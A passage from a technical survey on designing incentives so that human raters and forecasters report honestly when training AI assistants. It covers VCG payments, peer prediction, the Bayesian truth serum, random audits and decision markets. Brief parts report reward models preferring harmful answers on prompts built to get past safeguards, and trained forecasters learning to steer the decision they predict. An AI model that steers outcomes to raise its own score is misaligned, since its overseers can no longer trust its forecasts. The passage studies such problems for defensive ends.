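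When more of one feature means less of another, a rater can manipulate the median. Suppose the only answers are $(1,0)$, all detail, and $(0,1)$, all warmth, and the raters' weights are $(1, 0.9)$, $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.8, 1)$. If everyone reports honestly, the medians are 0.8 for detail and 0.9 for warmth, so the learner gives the warm answer. The first rater slightly prefers the detailed answer and can get it by reporting 0 for warmth, which lowers that median to 0.3. The total value to the raters then falls from 2.2 to 2. If an answer with full detail and full warmth were available, this rater would have no reason to lie.

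The hyperrectangle assumption also explains how the algorithm can approach the best welfare despite the limit of $1/k$. The proof of that limit uses answers that each have a feature no other answer has, so more of one feature means less of another. The assumption excludes such trade-offs, but many disputes about AI assistants are over trade-offs, such as how much useful information to withhold for safety.

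The coverage requirement is also stricter than usual. Learning from a fixed set of comparisons normally requires data that are informative about the best policy. But a liar may try to steer the learner towards some other policy, so the bound on gains from lying requires every rater's data to cover all policies. If the answers that a rater compares differ a tenth as much in warmth as in detail, the term for warmth in $\kappa_i$ is ten times the term for detail. Matching the precision for detail would then take 100 times as many comparisons. If the answers never differ in warmth, the guarantee doesn't limit what the rater could gain by lying about it. Raters can't worsen the coverage, since it depends on which pairs they see and not on their choices.

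Other methods offer narrower protection. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that each group of raters wants only to make its favourite answer as likely as possible. Its method gives groups no reason to lie about their favourite and limits what they can gain in equilibrium by lying about the rest of their ranking. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that honesty is always a best choice for two parties who repeatedly select the outputs used to train later models. This result applies in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so a party might still gain by lying over a few generations of models.

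### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honesty a best choice without restricting the available answers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share a model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. The developer then trains the shared model to maximise the total reported value, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

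Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying about its preferences. If it gives every answer some positive value and likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite, because the model then gives that answer less often, whatever the other groups report.

The remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool of auction theory that charges participants for the harm they do to others. Group $i$ pays

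$$p_i = V_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - V_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i),$$

where $V_{-i}$ is the total value to all the other groups, minus the drift penalty. Suppose the two original raters from the example of detail and warmth faced this charge, with no drift penalty. If the first rater is honest, the learner picks $a$, as it would have done for the second rater alone, so the charge is zero and the first rater keeps a utility of 1/2. If the first rater lies, the learner picks $b$ and the second rater's utility drops from 1/2 to 0. The first rater has to pay that 1/2 out of a utility of 3/4, which leaves 1/4.

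Sun and colleagues prove that for common drift penalties, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A company could therefore pay its raters a fixed wage and deduct the charge from it. But raters would lose money for sincere opinions that changed the outcome, and the company would have to know how many dollars one point of utility was worth to each of them. Coalitions, such as political blocs, can also manipulate these payments, as they can in regression.

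Calculating the charges exactly requires an extra training run for each participant, to find out what the model would have been like without them. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but can make some charges negative. They also suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. If the learner measures the reported values of a group of $w$ members with an error of up to $\epsilon$ per member, the group can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by lying about its preferences.

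In simulations with Llama 2 7B, a small language model, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. In another test, one group valued faithful summaries and the other valued overall summary quality. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With payments, a group got the highest utility by reporting honestly in every case tested. The simulations used reward models in place of people and covered only these two simple lies.

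Other payment schemes cover different situations. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) designs payments for advertisers who want to influence a model's answers. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has raters report probabilities instead of single choices and uses ideas from mechanism design to keep those reports truthful. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) also considers raters' effort, since they may choose carelessly as well as dishonestly. The section "Theory: rewarding honest answers that nobody can check" covers payment for careful work.

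### Weighting raters and discarding labels

A developer could also give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust the raters' weights over time so that the most accurate ones gain influence. Under their assumptions, raters have an incentive to be honest, and the total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas under simple averaging it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But measuring accuracy requires something to compare the ratings with, and a dispute about values may have no correct answer.

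*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to weight ratings from ordinary, unvetted users. It uses two models with a known gap in performance, because a careful user should tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. This can identify people who click at random, but a rater who wants to steer the assistant on taxes could answer carefully on every other subject and still earn a high weight.

Another group of defences tolerates some fraction of bad labels, whatever their cause. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, look for policies that remain nearly optimal when an adversary has altered some of the comparisons. This approach protects against raters with any motive, but only while the altered share stays small. It doesn't discourage lying, so that share may grow if more raters find they have something to gain.

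Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, try to find the bad labels and remove them. In tests where they knew which labels were wrong, their method detected them accurately. When they applied it to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, it flagged a substantial number of labels, and removing those labels improved the results of several training methods.

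Such filters can't distinguish lies from unusual but sincere opinions. Consistency isn't a reliable test of honesty either, because a rater with a political goal may be more consistent than one who is honestly undecided. A filter like the one Ghafouri and colleagues applied could therefore increase a bloc's share of the remaining data.

### What researchers have tested on real ratings

Several of these papers use choices made by real people, but none seems to have given raters a stake and checked whether they lied. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language-model answers, and did the same for decisions about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. They then calculated how well various methods would have served these people, assuming the estimated preferences were correct. Following a random rater lost only a limited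 part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because none contained the worst case, in which a minority's strong preference conflicts with a majority's weak one. With the language-model answers, however, this method left some people worse off than random choice would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to detect disagreement among raters, again on HH-RLHF. Some of the dataset's raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the reward model was trained without data on which criterion each rater had used. The method learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the two sets of ratings were mixed, compared with 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness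 ratings alone.

They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so that a high score from one set of raters couldn't outweigh a very low score from the other. With ordinary training on the mixed data, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Under the cautious rule, one version of their method reduced this to 13.4%, but accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The rule could be risky with strategic raters, because if the assistant avoids any answer that a small share of raters score very low, a bloc can suppress an answer by pretending to find it terrible.

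## Theory: rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

A developer can pay raters for honesty instead of charging them for their influence. This is simple when the truth is soon known, as with a weather forecast. For a restaurant review or a judgement about a long AI-written report, the truth may never be known, and the developer can only compare raters' answers with each other.

The obvious scheme, paying raters to agree, penalises honest people whose experience was unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are good. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should still estimate a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so if raters were paid to agree, this buyer would do better to report a good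 experience.

### Scoring a report as a forecast

Miller and colleagues propose peer prediction, which rewards a report by how well it predicts the reports of others. Suppose two raters judge whether an assistant's answer to a medical question is correct. "Correct" and "wrong" are equally likely beforehand, and each rater independently sees the truth with probability 0.8. A rater who sees "correct" expects the other to say "correct" with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a rater who sees "wrong" expects this with probability 0.32.

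The developer treats each report as a forecast $q$ of the chance that the other rater says "correct", so $q$ is 0.68 for a report of "correct" and 0.32 for a report of "wrong". It then pays

$$1 - (o - q)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the other rater says "correct" and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states its true belief. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ loses $(p-q)^2$ on average by forecasting $q$ instead. If the other rater is honest, an honest report earns 0.78 on average and a lie earns 0.65, so lying costs $(0.68-0.32)^2$, or about 0.13.

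Raters have to share the developer's beliefs, though they don't have to do this arithmetic. Suppose a rater thinks 90% of the assistant's answers are correct, while the developer's forecasts assume 50%. After seeing "wrong", this rater still gives the other rater a 0.62 chance of saying "correct". That is closer to 0.68 than to 0.32, so the rater expects to earn more by lying. Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters about such beliefs separately, before they see the item.

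### Comparing the stake with the score

A rater who owns shares in the company that built the assistant may gain from a verdict of "correct" apart from the score. If that gain is more than 0.13 on the score's scale, the rater does better by lying. The standard theorems assume there is no such stake. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) states the assumption that participants care about the reports only because they affect their payment, which excludes a reviewer who wants to send more business to a restaurant.

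Miller and colleagues propose handling conflicts of interest by multiplying all the payments until the score outweighs the stake. If the lie is worth $1, the developer has to multiply the score by at least 7.7. That may be affordable, but the multiplier rises steeply as the questions get harder. With raters who are right 60% of the time, the two forecasts are 0.52 and 0.48, lying lowers the expected score by only 0.0016, and the multiplier is 625. The developer could subtract a fixed sum from every payment to keep the average down, but offsetting a $1 stake would still make an honest rater's pay vary by $25 depending on the other rater's answer.

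Payments that vary this much cause another problem, because the proofs assume that a rater values every extra point equally. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives the counterexample of student graders who care about their final letter grade and not the exact score behind it. It proposes mechanisms under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that each point adds the same amount to the chance of winning.

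Setting the multiplier for the payments also requires knowing which lie reduces a rater's expected payment the least. The formula that Miller and colleagues use compares honesty with always giving the preferred report. That comparison is enough when there are two possible reports, but on a five-star scale, a rater can be honest about the bad restaurants and misreport only the close cases. If four stars translates into a 60% forecast that the next reviewer will recommend the restaurant, and five stars into 68%, then changing a four to a five lowers the expected payment by 0.0064 before multiplication. The multiplier therefore has to be about 20 times larger than for the medical raters.

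No multiplier helps if too many of the other raters are lying. Suppose 30% of the pool always says "correct" and the developer doesn't know it. A rater who sees "wrong" then expects a randomly chosen peer to say "correct" with probability 0.52, so even a rater with no stake expects to earn slightly more by saying "correct" too. Lying starts to pay more than honesty when about 26% of the pool always says "correct", and beyond that point raising the payments only increases the gain from lying. This matters because raters often share a stake, which gives them a reason to lie in the same direction.

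*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to AI agents that report and act repeatedly, and defines a "critical peer-score scale" for deterring false reports. Its theorem assumes that the scoring doesn't affect what the agents do later. This is a strong assumption because a score can reveal information about other agents' reports.

### Agreeing without looking

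Raters can also earn more by not looking at the answers. If both always say "correct", each forecast of 0.68 comes true and each rater earns about 0.90, compared with 0.78 for honesty. A rater who says "wrong" while the other says "correct" earns only 0.54, so neither gains by changing their report alone. Game theorists call this equilibrium uninformative because the reports don't depend on what either rater saw.

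Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, with two raters, one yes-or-no question and no information beyond their answers, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Miller and colleagues partly remedy this by funding each rater's payment from another's, so that the total is always zero. The raters then can't all gain by colluding, but always saying "correct" still pays as well as honesty and takes no effort.

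With more raters, the developer can choose a scoring rule under which honest reporting earns the most. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to do this for yes-or-no questions when the developer knows the prior probabilities. This method can't work for the medical raters, because "correct" and "wrong" were equally likely. If they all reported the opposite of what they saw, their reports would follow the same pattern as honest ones and earn the same amount.

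### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the prior. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns the information score

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean. The score therefore favours answers that turn out more common than people predicted. It works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

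Suppose a large group of the medical raters judges a correct answer. About 80% say "correct", but those who saw "wrong" predicted that only 32% would, so the average prediction is 58%. "Correct" scores 0.31 and "wrong" scores $-0.62$. A rater who saw "correct" can't be sure of being in the majority, but expects to score 0.13 by answering honestly and $-0.43$ by lying. If everyone says "correct" and predicts that everyone will, the information score is zero.

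The raters must still share a prior and believe that the others are honest, and the proof needs a very large group. Raters also get a separate score for accurate predictions. In the zero-sum version of the method, the two scores add up to zero across the group, so the average total is the same whether everyone says "correct" or everyone is honest. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that a later version for small groups has a worse problem, because giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward.

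### Scoring across many questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several questions to distinguish real agreement from automatic agreement. They reward two raters for agreeing on the same question and subtract how often their answers to different questions agree. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write a score of this kind for two hospitals that label the same $N$ medical images:

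$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_j].$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two raters' labels for image $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. Honest medical raters agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of mismatched ones, so they earn 0.18. Raters who both always say "correct" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing, as do raters who toss coins.

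A single lie lowers a rater's expected score by 0.36 on this scale if the other rater is honest. The bloc that broke the original method does less damage here. If 30% of the pool always says "correct", a lie still lowers the expected score by 0.25, because agreeing with a bloc member adds nothing to the score on average. A rater whose stake in the outcome is larger than that still gains by lying.

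The reward for honesty is small when one answer is rare. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, honest raters with the same accuracy earn about 0.007 per question. Much of AI oversight involves looking for rare failures, and a developer would have to multiply the score many times to make looking worth the raters' effort.

Scales with more than two options need another change. Two essay graders who see similar quality may well give neighbouring grades, so they can agree more often by merging grades 1 and 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from online courses for the condition that makes the simple score safe from this strategy. It held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism gives full credit for any two grades that occur together more often than chance, so graders gain nothing by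 merging them. No strategy then scores higher than honesty, and grading without reading the essay scores strictly lower.

That guarantee allows ties, which are a problem when a reporter has a stake in the outcome. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honesty is strictly best only if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. If "good" and "excellent" tend to occur together and neither tends to occur with "poor", the mechanism pays the same for both, and even the smallest stake in higher grades is enough reason to report every "good" as "excellent".

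### Paying for information

The multi-question scores are examples of a more general idea, which is to pay raters for how much their reports reveal about each other's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe a family of measures for this, called $f$-mutual information. One of them is

$$\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability that one rater reports $x$ and the other $y$. For honest medical raters, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34. They would each be 0.25 if the reports were unrelated, so the measure is $4 \times 0.09 = 0.36$. If one rater turns half of their "wrong" verdicts into "correct", it falls to 0.18. Distorting a report without knowing what the other rater saw can never increase the measure.

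The developer has to estimate such measures from the reports. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, has no exact unbiased estimate from any fixed number of questions. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), by Yuqing Kong, avoids this by using the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For the honest raters, that is

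$$0.34\times 0.34 - 0.16\times 0.16 = 0.09.$$

If a rater changes half of their "wrong" verdicts to "correct", the determinant halves, and if they always say "correct", it falls to zero. The mechanism computes a determinant from each of two separate batches of questions and multiplies them. The product is an unbiased estimate of the squared determinant, up to a constant factor. With $C$ possible answers, the mechanism needs only $2C$ questions, which is four for the medical raters, who have two possible answers.

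Its guarantee is also stronger. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines a mechanism as dominantly truthful if honesty gives a rater the highest expected payment whatever strategy the others use. Raters no longer have to believe their peers are honest, although honesty pays strictly more than uninformative answers only if they are.

| Method | What it assumes about beliefs | Fewest questions and raters | Everyone giving the same answer, compared with honesty |
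|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | Raters share a prior that the developer knows | 1 question, 2 raters | Can pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | Raters share a prior; the developer needn't know it | 1 question, a very large group | Lower information score; same total if zero-sum |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Raters do better than guessing on yes-or-no questions | 3 questions, 2 raters | Pays less |
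| Correlated Agreement | The developer knows which answers go together, or learns it from many questions | 3 questions, 2 raters | Pays less |
| Determinant | The developer needs no prior | $2C$ questions, 2 raters | Pays less |

The last three methods also require questions that look alike beforehand. Correlated Agreement further requires the questions to arrive in random order, so that two raters can't coordinate a different strategy for each one. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee holds even if raters vary their strategy from question to question, but it rules out collusion by assuming that raters don't know who their peers are, and they may be able to coordinate without knowing that.

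### Coordinating on something easy to see

Suppose half of the assistant's answers are long, and both medical raters say "correct" for the long ones and "wrong" for the rest. Their ratings always match on the same question and match half the time on different questions. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they score $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, compared with 0.18 for careful, honest work. They also earn more than they would for honest work under the determinant rule.

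*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. If a rule bases payments only on the reports, with no information about how they relate to the truth, it can't distinguish which of several signals raters are reporting. When raters can see an easy signal without effort and careful judgement takes effort, there is always some situation in which reporting the easy signal leaves every rater better off. The proofs for dominantly truthful mechanisms don't contradict this, because they assume that each rater sees only one signal per question.

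When pay depends on agreeing with others, experts may do best by hiding what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert has a reason to say Florida too. Their solution assumes that people who know more can also predict what people who know less would say. Raters give their own judgement and, optionally, a hasty rater's likely verdict, and they earn extra for what the careful judgement adds. The developer has to know which kinds of signal are more valuable, or collect enough answers to find out.

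Raters could use a stake to coordinate their answers, just as they could use length. If every rater knows which answers favour a certain political party, they can easily mark those "correct" and the others "wrong", and the raters who care about the party would do so even without a reward. Peer scoring would then reward people for pushing the result in the direction they wanted.

### Checking a random sample

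The developer can break such coordination by comparing some reports with the truth, or with the verdict of a trusted expert. In the simplest scheme, which Gao and colleagues analyse, raters get a fixed payment unless the developer happens to check their report, in which case their pay depends on whether it was right. Honest work is then the best choice whatever the other raters do, provided that the probability of a check is at least

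$$p = \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{expected pay for careful work if checked} - \text{expected pay for the best shortcut if checked}}.$$

Suppose careful work raises a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 80%, and a correct report earns $10 if it is checked. Careful work then adds $3 to the expected payment for a checked report. If the rater values the effort at 30 cents, checking one report in ten is enough to cover it. With a $100 bonus, checking one in a hundred is enough.

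Gao and colleagues prove that rewarding peer agreement on the unchecked reports can't reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Their proof covers every method of this kind they knew of. When others coordinate on length, a rater earns a higher peer score by joining them, and the checks have to outweigh that reward too. For the medical raters, assuming that they don't mind the effort and that a check uses the same scale as the peer score, the developer would have to check about 52% of reports before honesty earned the group as much as coordinating on length. If unchecked reports earned fixed pay instead, any positive rate of checking would be enough.

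Dasgupta and Ghosh had reached the opposite view, dismissing random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale that incentives require. The views differ partly because Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points. A developer who pays in money can't keep raising the bonus to save on checks. Dasgupta and Ghosh do find a use for trusted raters. If there is any chance, however small, that a trusted rater also judges each question, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their mechanism. But with a 1% chance, the first rater to stop always saying "correct" earns only 0.0018 per question, so the payments would have to be very large to cover the effort.

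Comparing reports with a peer's is less effective at deterring a rater with a stake from lying when the questions are harder. If the rater and an honest peer are each right 80% of the time, a lie reduces the rater's chance of matching the truth from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of matching the peer from 0.68 to 0.32. For the same bonus, comparing every report with a peer's therefore deters lies about as well as checking 60% of them against the truth. If both are right only 60% of the time, it deters lies about as well as checking 20%, because the peer's mistakes weaken the comparison in addition to the rater's.

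Peer scoring can be cheaper when raters are accurate, trusted verdicts are expensive and most peers have no stake. Random checks are safer when many raters share a stake, because telling the same lie doesn't make it match the truth. If the developer checks 5% of reports, the bonus for a correct report has to exceed $33 to deter a lie worth $1, whether one rater has the stake or all of them do. Checks work only if raters can't tell in advance which reports will be checked and the trusted expert doesn't share their stake. They don't work for matters of pure taste, or for forecasts of what a new model would do after release if those forecasts lead the developer to hold it back.

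## Theory: forecasts from experts who care about the decision

A forecast of rain is easy to check, but the forecaster may have a reason to lie if somebody will act on it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain at the weekend so she can decide whether to hold a civic ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

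### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the mayor pays by the quadratic rule from the previous section, $S(q,o) = 1-(o-q)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is proper, which means that for every belief $p$ and every forecast $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\,S(p,o) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\,S(q,o).$$

It is also strictly proper, because only the honest forecast reaches the maximum. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that a flat payment of $5 is proper too, but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

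Every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve $G(p)$, the payment that an honest forecaster with belief $p$ expects. For the quadratic rule, $G(p) = 1 - p(1-p)$. If the forecast stays fixed at $q$ while the belief $p$ varies, the expected payment follows a straight line that touches the curve at $q$. The line never rises above the curve, so a forecaster with any other belief can't gain by reporting $q$. Under the quadratic rule, the gap between the line and the curve is $(p-q)^2$, the loss from the previous section.

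The curve also shows that an honest forecaster has a higher expected score when the outcome is easier to predict. The expected score is 0.75 for a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and 1 for a forecaster who is certain. This does no harm if the forecaster can't affect what happens.

### How a small stake distorts the forecast

Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors if the forecast is at least 0.5, and the kickback is worth 0.01 on the score's scale. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.45 loses 0.0025 by reporting 0.50 and gains 0.01 from the move. The forecaster benefits from the same lie for any belief between 0.40 and 0.50, but below 0.40 the loss in score exceeds the kickback.

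Higher pay reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. If the mayor multiplies the score by 100, the forecaster lies only when the belief is between 0.49 and 0.50. With any multiplier, a lie lowers expected pay by less than 0.01 if the belief is close enough to the threshold. The medical raters in the previous section could say only "correct" or "wrong", so every lie lowered their expected pay by at least some minimum amount, and a large enough multiplier could deter it.

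The mayor could raise her threshold to 0.60, as the examiners raised the cutoff in the exam. The forecaster would then report any belief between 0.50 and 0.60 as 0.60, and the mayor would choose the right venue each time. But she would no longer learn the exact chance of rain, and she would need to know the size of the kickback to set the threshold.

She could also keep the threshold secret, but Boutilier notes that secrecy only reduces the incentive to lie. If the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, exaggerating by $x$ brings an average gain of $0.01x$ and a loss of $x^2$. The forecaster then does best by adding half a percentage point to the forecast.

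### Compensation for the unwelcome decision

The mayor can restore honesty by paying the forecaster an extra 0.01 whenever the ceremony stays outdoors. Both decisions are then worth 0.01 to the forecaster, and the forecast affects only the score. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that a payment $C$ makes honesty a best choice exactly when it has the form

$$C(q,o) = S(q,o) - b(d(q),o).$$

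Here $S$ is any proper scoring rule, $d(q)$ is the decision that follows the forecast, and $b$ is what the expert gains from that decision if the outcome is $o$. Deducting 0.01 when the ceremony moves indoors would therefore work as well as adding 0.01 when it stays outdoors. The mayor can still keep her threshold secret, as long as she promises to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

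An expert may refuse to take part if the deductions are too large, or if the decision maker seems likely to choose the expert's favourite option anyway. To prevent this, the payment rule must leave an honest expert at least as well off as the favourite option would. The cheapest such rule pays the forecaster 0.01 when the ceremony stays outdoors and nothing otherwise. But every forecast is then equally profitable, so the mayor has to pay extra to give the forecaster a reason to be accurate. If she consults several experts with a stake, Boutilier sees no general way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number.

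Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between 0.008 and 0.012, and she pays 0.01 as compensation. If the true value is 0.012, the forecaster still gains 0.002 from a move indoors and will report any belief between about 0.455 and 0.50 as 0.50. Without compensation, the forecaster would lie about any belief between about 0.39 and 0.50. The compensation offsets five sixths of the stake but removes only about 59% of the range in which the forecaster lies, because the width of that range is proportional to the square root of the remaining stake.

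Boutilier's general bound has the same square root. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's gains to within a range of width $\delta$, and always uses the same point in the range as the estimate, such as the midpoint, then the expert can gain at most $\delta$ by lying. The forecast $q$ that pays best satisfies

$$|q-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the minimum curvature of $G$. The quadratic rule has a curvature of 2, so for the mayor, with $\delta = 0.004$, the bound is about 0.063.

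These lies do limited damage because they change the decision only near the threshold, where the mayor loses little by picking the wrong venue. She can therefore save money by using a rule that penalizes errors heavily only around 0.5. But she probably can't rely on asking the forecaster about the kickback. Boutilier mentions preliminary results suggesting that, if the decision maker always takes the best decision, no rule can generally get the forecaster to report both the stake and the forecast truthfully.

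### Options that nobody tries

The mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but a company choosing between solar and wind power will see only how its chosen investment turns out. Chen and colleagues show how this can make lying profitable even for an expert with no stake in the choice.

In their example, a company chooses between solar and wind according to which one a market forecasts is more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance, and the market pays experts for improving it. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind and never tests the correction about solar, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for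 the correction under a version of the quadratic rule that doubles the squared error.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a general result that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010. Suppose a decision maker relies on one expert and always takes the option with the best forecast. Then no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the expert's honest advice leads to the best option. In their example, one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the expert reports honestly, the decision maker picks the first project, and the expert scores 0.75 on average under the quadratic rule. If the expert claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second. The second project's outcome is easier to predict because it will probably fail, so the expert scores about 0.81 on average.

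Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, collect a separate forecast for each option and then use the forecasts to choose one. To make honesty the best choice, the decision maker has to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If option $a$ has probability $\phi_a$, the expected payment is

$$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{1}{\phi_a}\,S(q_a,p_a) = \sum_a S(q_a,p_a),$$

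where $S(q_a,p_a)$ is the expected score of forecast $q_a$ given the belief $p_a$. This is what the expert would earn if the company tried every option. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The expert's correction about solar is now worth 2/9 on average whichever option looks better, and the false claim about wind costs 0.32.

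*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that ordinary trading can provide the same expected payments. A security that would normally pay one dollar if its outcome occurs instead pays $1/\phi_a$ dollars if the outcome occurs and the company chose option $a$, and nothing if the company chose another option.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs the random choice, since nobody has a reason to be accurate about an option that the company will certainly not try. The company must therefore sometimes invest in what it believes is the worse option, and experts must believe that it will. The rarer such choices are, the larger the payments must be. For an option with a 1% chance of being chosen, scores must be multiplied by 100.

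Random choice and compensation solve different problems. Boutilier assumes that the outcome is visible after either decision, while Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option the company picks. When neither assumption holds, the company can combine the methods by dividing the score by the probability it gave the chosen option and deducting what the expert gains from that option, if it knows that gain.

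### Ways to keep choosing the best option

The company could instead offer a single expert a share of the profit and ask for a recommendation. The expert then wants the most profitable option, and the company can always follow the advice. But this works only if the measure of success captures everything the company cares about and the share outweighs any private stake the expert has. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine recommendations from several experts.

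Another way is to have experts forecast a proxy, something the company will observe whatever it decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose using the company's private evidence about each option as the proxy. Experts forecast what that evidence shows, and the company scores them against it and then takes the best option. If the company has no evidence of its own, it can give one expert a share of the profit in return for that expert's evidence, or obtain evidence from two experts through peer prediction. The experts' evidence must be independent of the proxy, apart from what both reveal about the option, and the experts must not collude with whoever supplies the proxy.

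An expert loses less by lying when the forecast is scored against a noisy proxy instead of the truth. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. An expert who thinks an option has a 20% chance of being good should therefore forecast favourable evidence with probability 0.4. Pretending that the chance is 80% raises this forecast to 0.6 and lowers the expert's expected score by 0.04, compared with 0.36 if the company could score the forecast against the truth. The company would therefore have to pay nine times as much to deter this lie.

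Hudson's solution is to score two or more experts against each other. With two, each receives their own score minus the other's, so steering the company towards a predictable option raises both scores and benefits neither. The company takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option and picks the option that then looks best. Suppose both experts claim that the project with a 50% chance of success has only a 20% chance. Either of them can switch the choice back by telling the truth, and earns $(0.5-0.2)^2 = 0.09$ from the other. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it, though forecasts for the other options may still be wrong.

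The proof assumes all the experts know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both would gain more than 0.09 from the second project, neither would correct the other's lie. Hudson also tested the method by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Ordinary training rewarded the networks for influencing the choice, and their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

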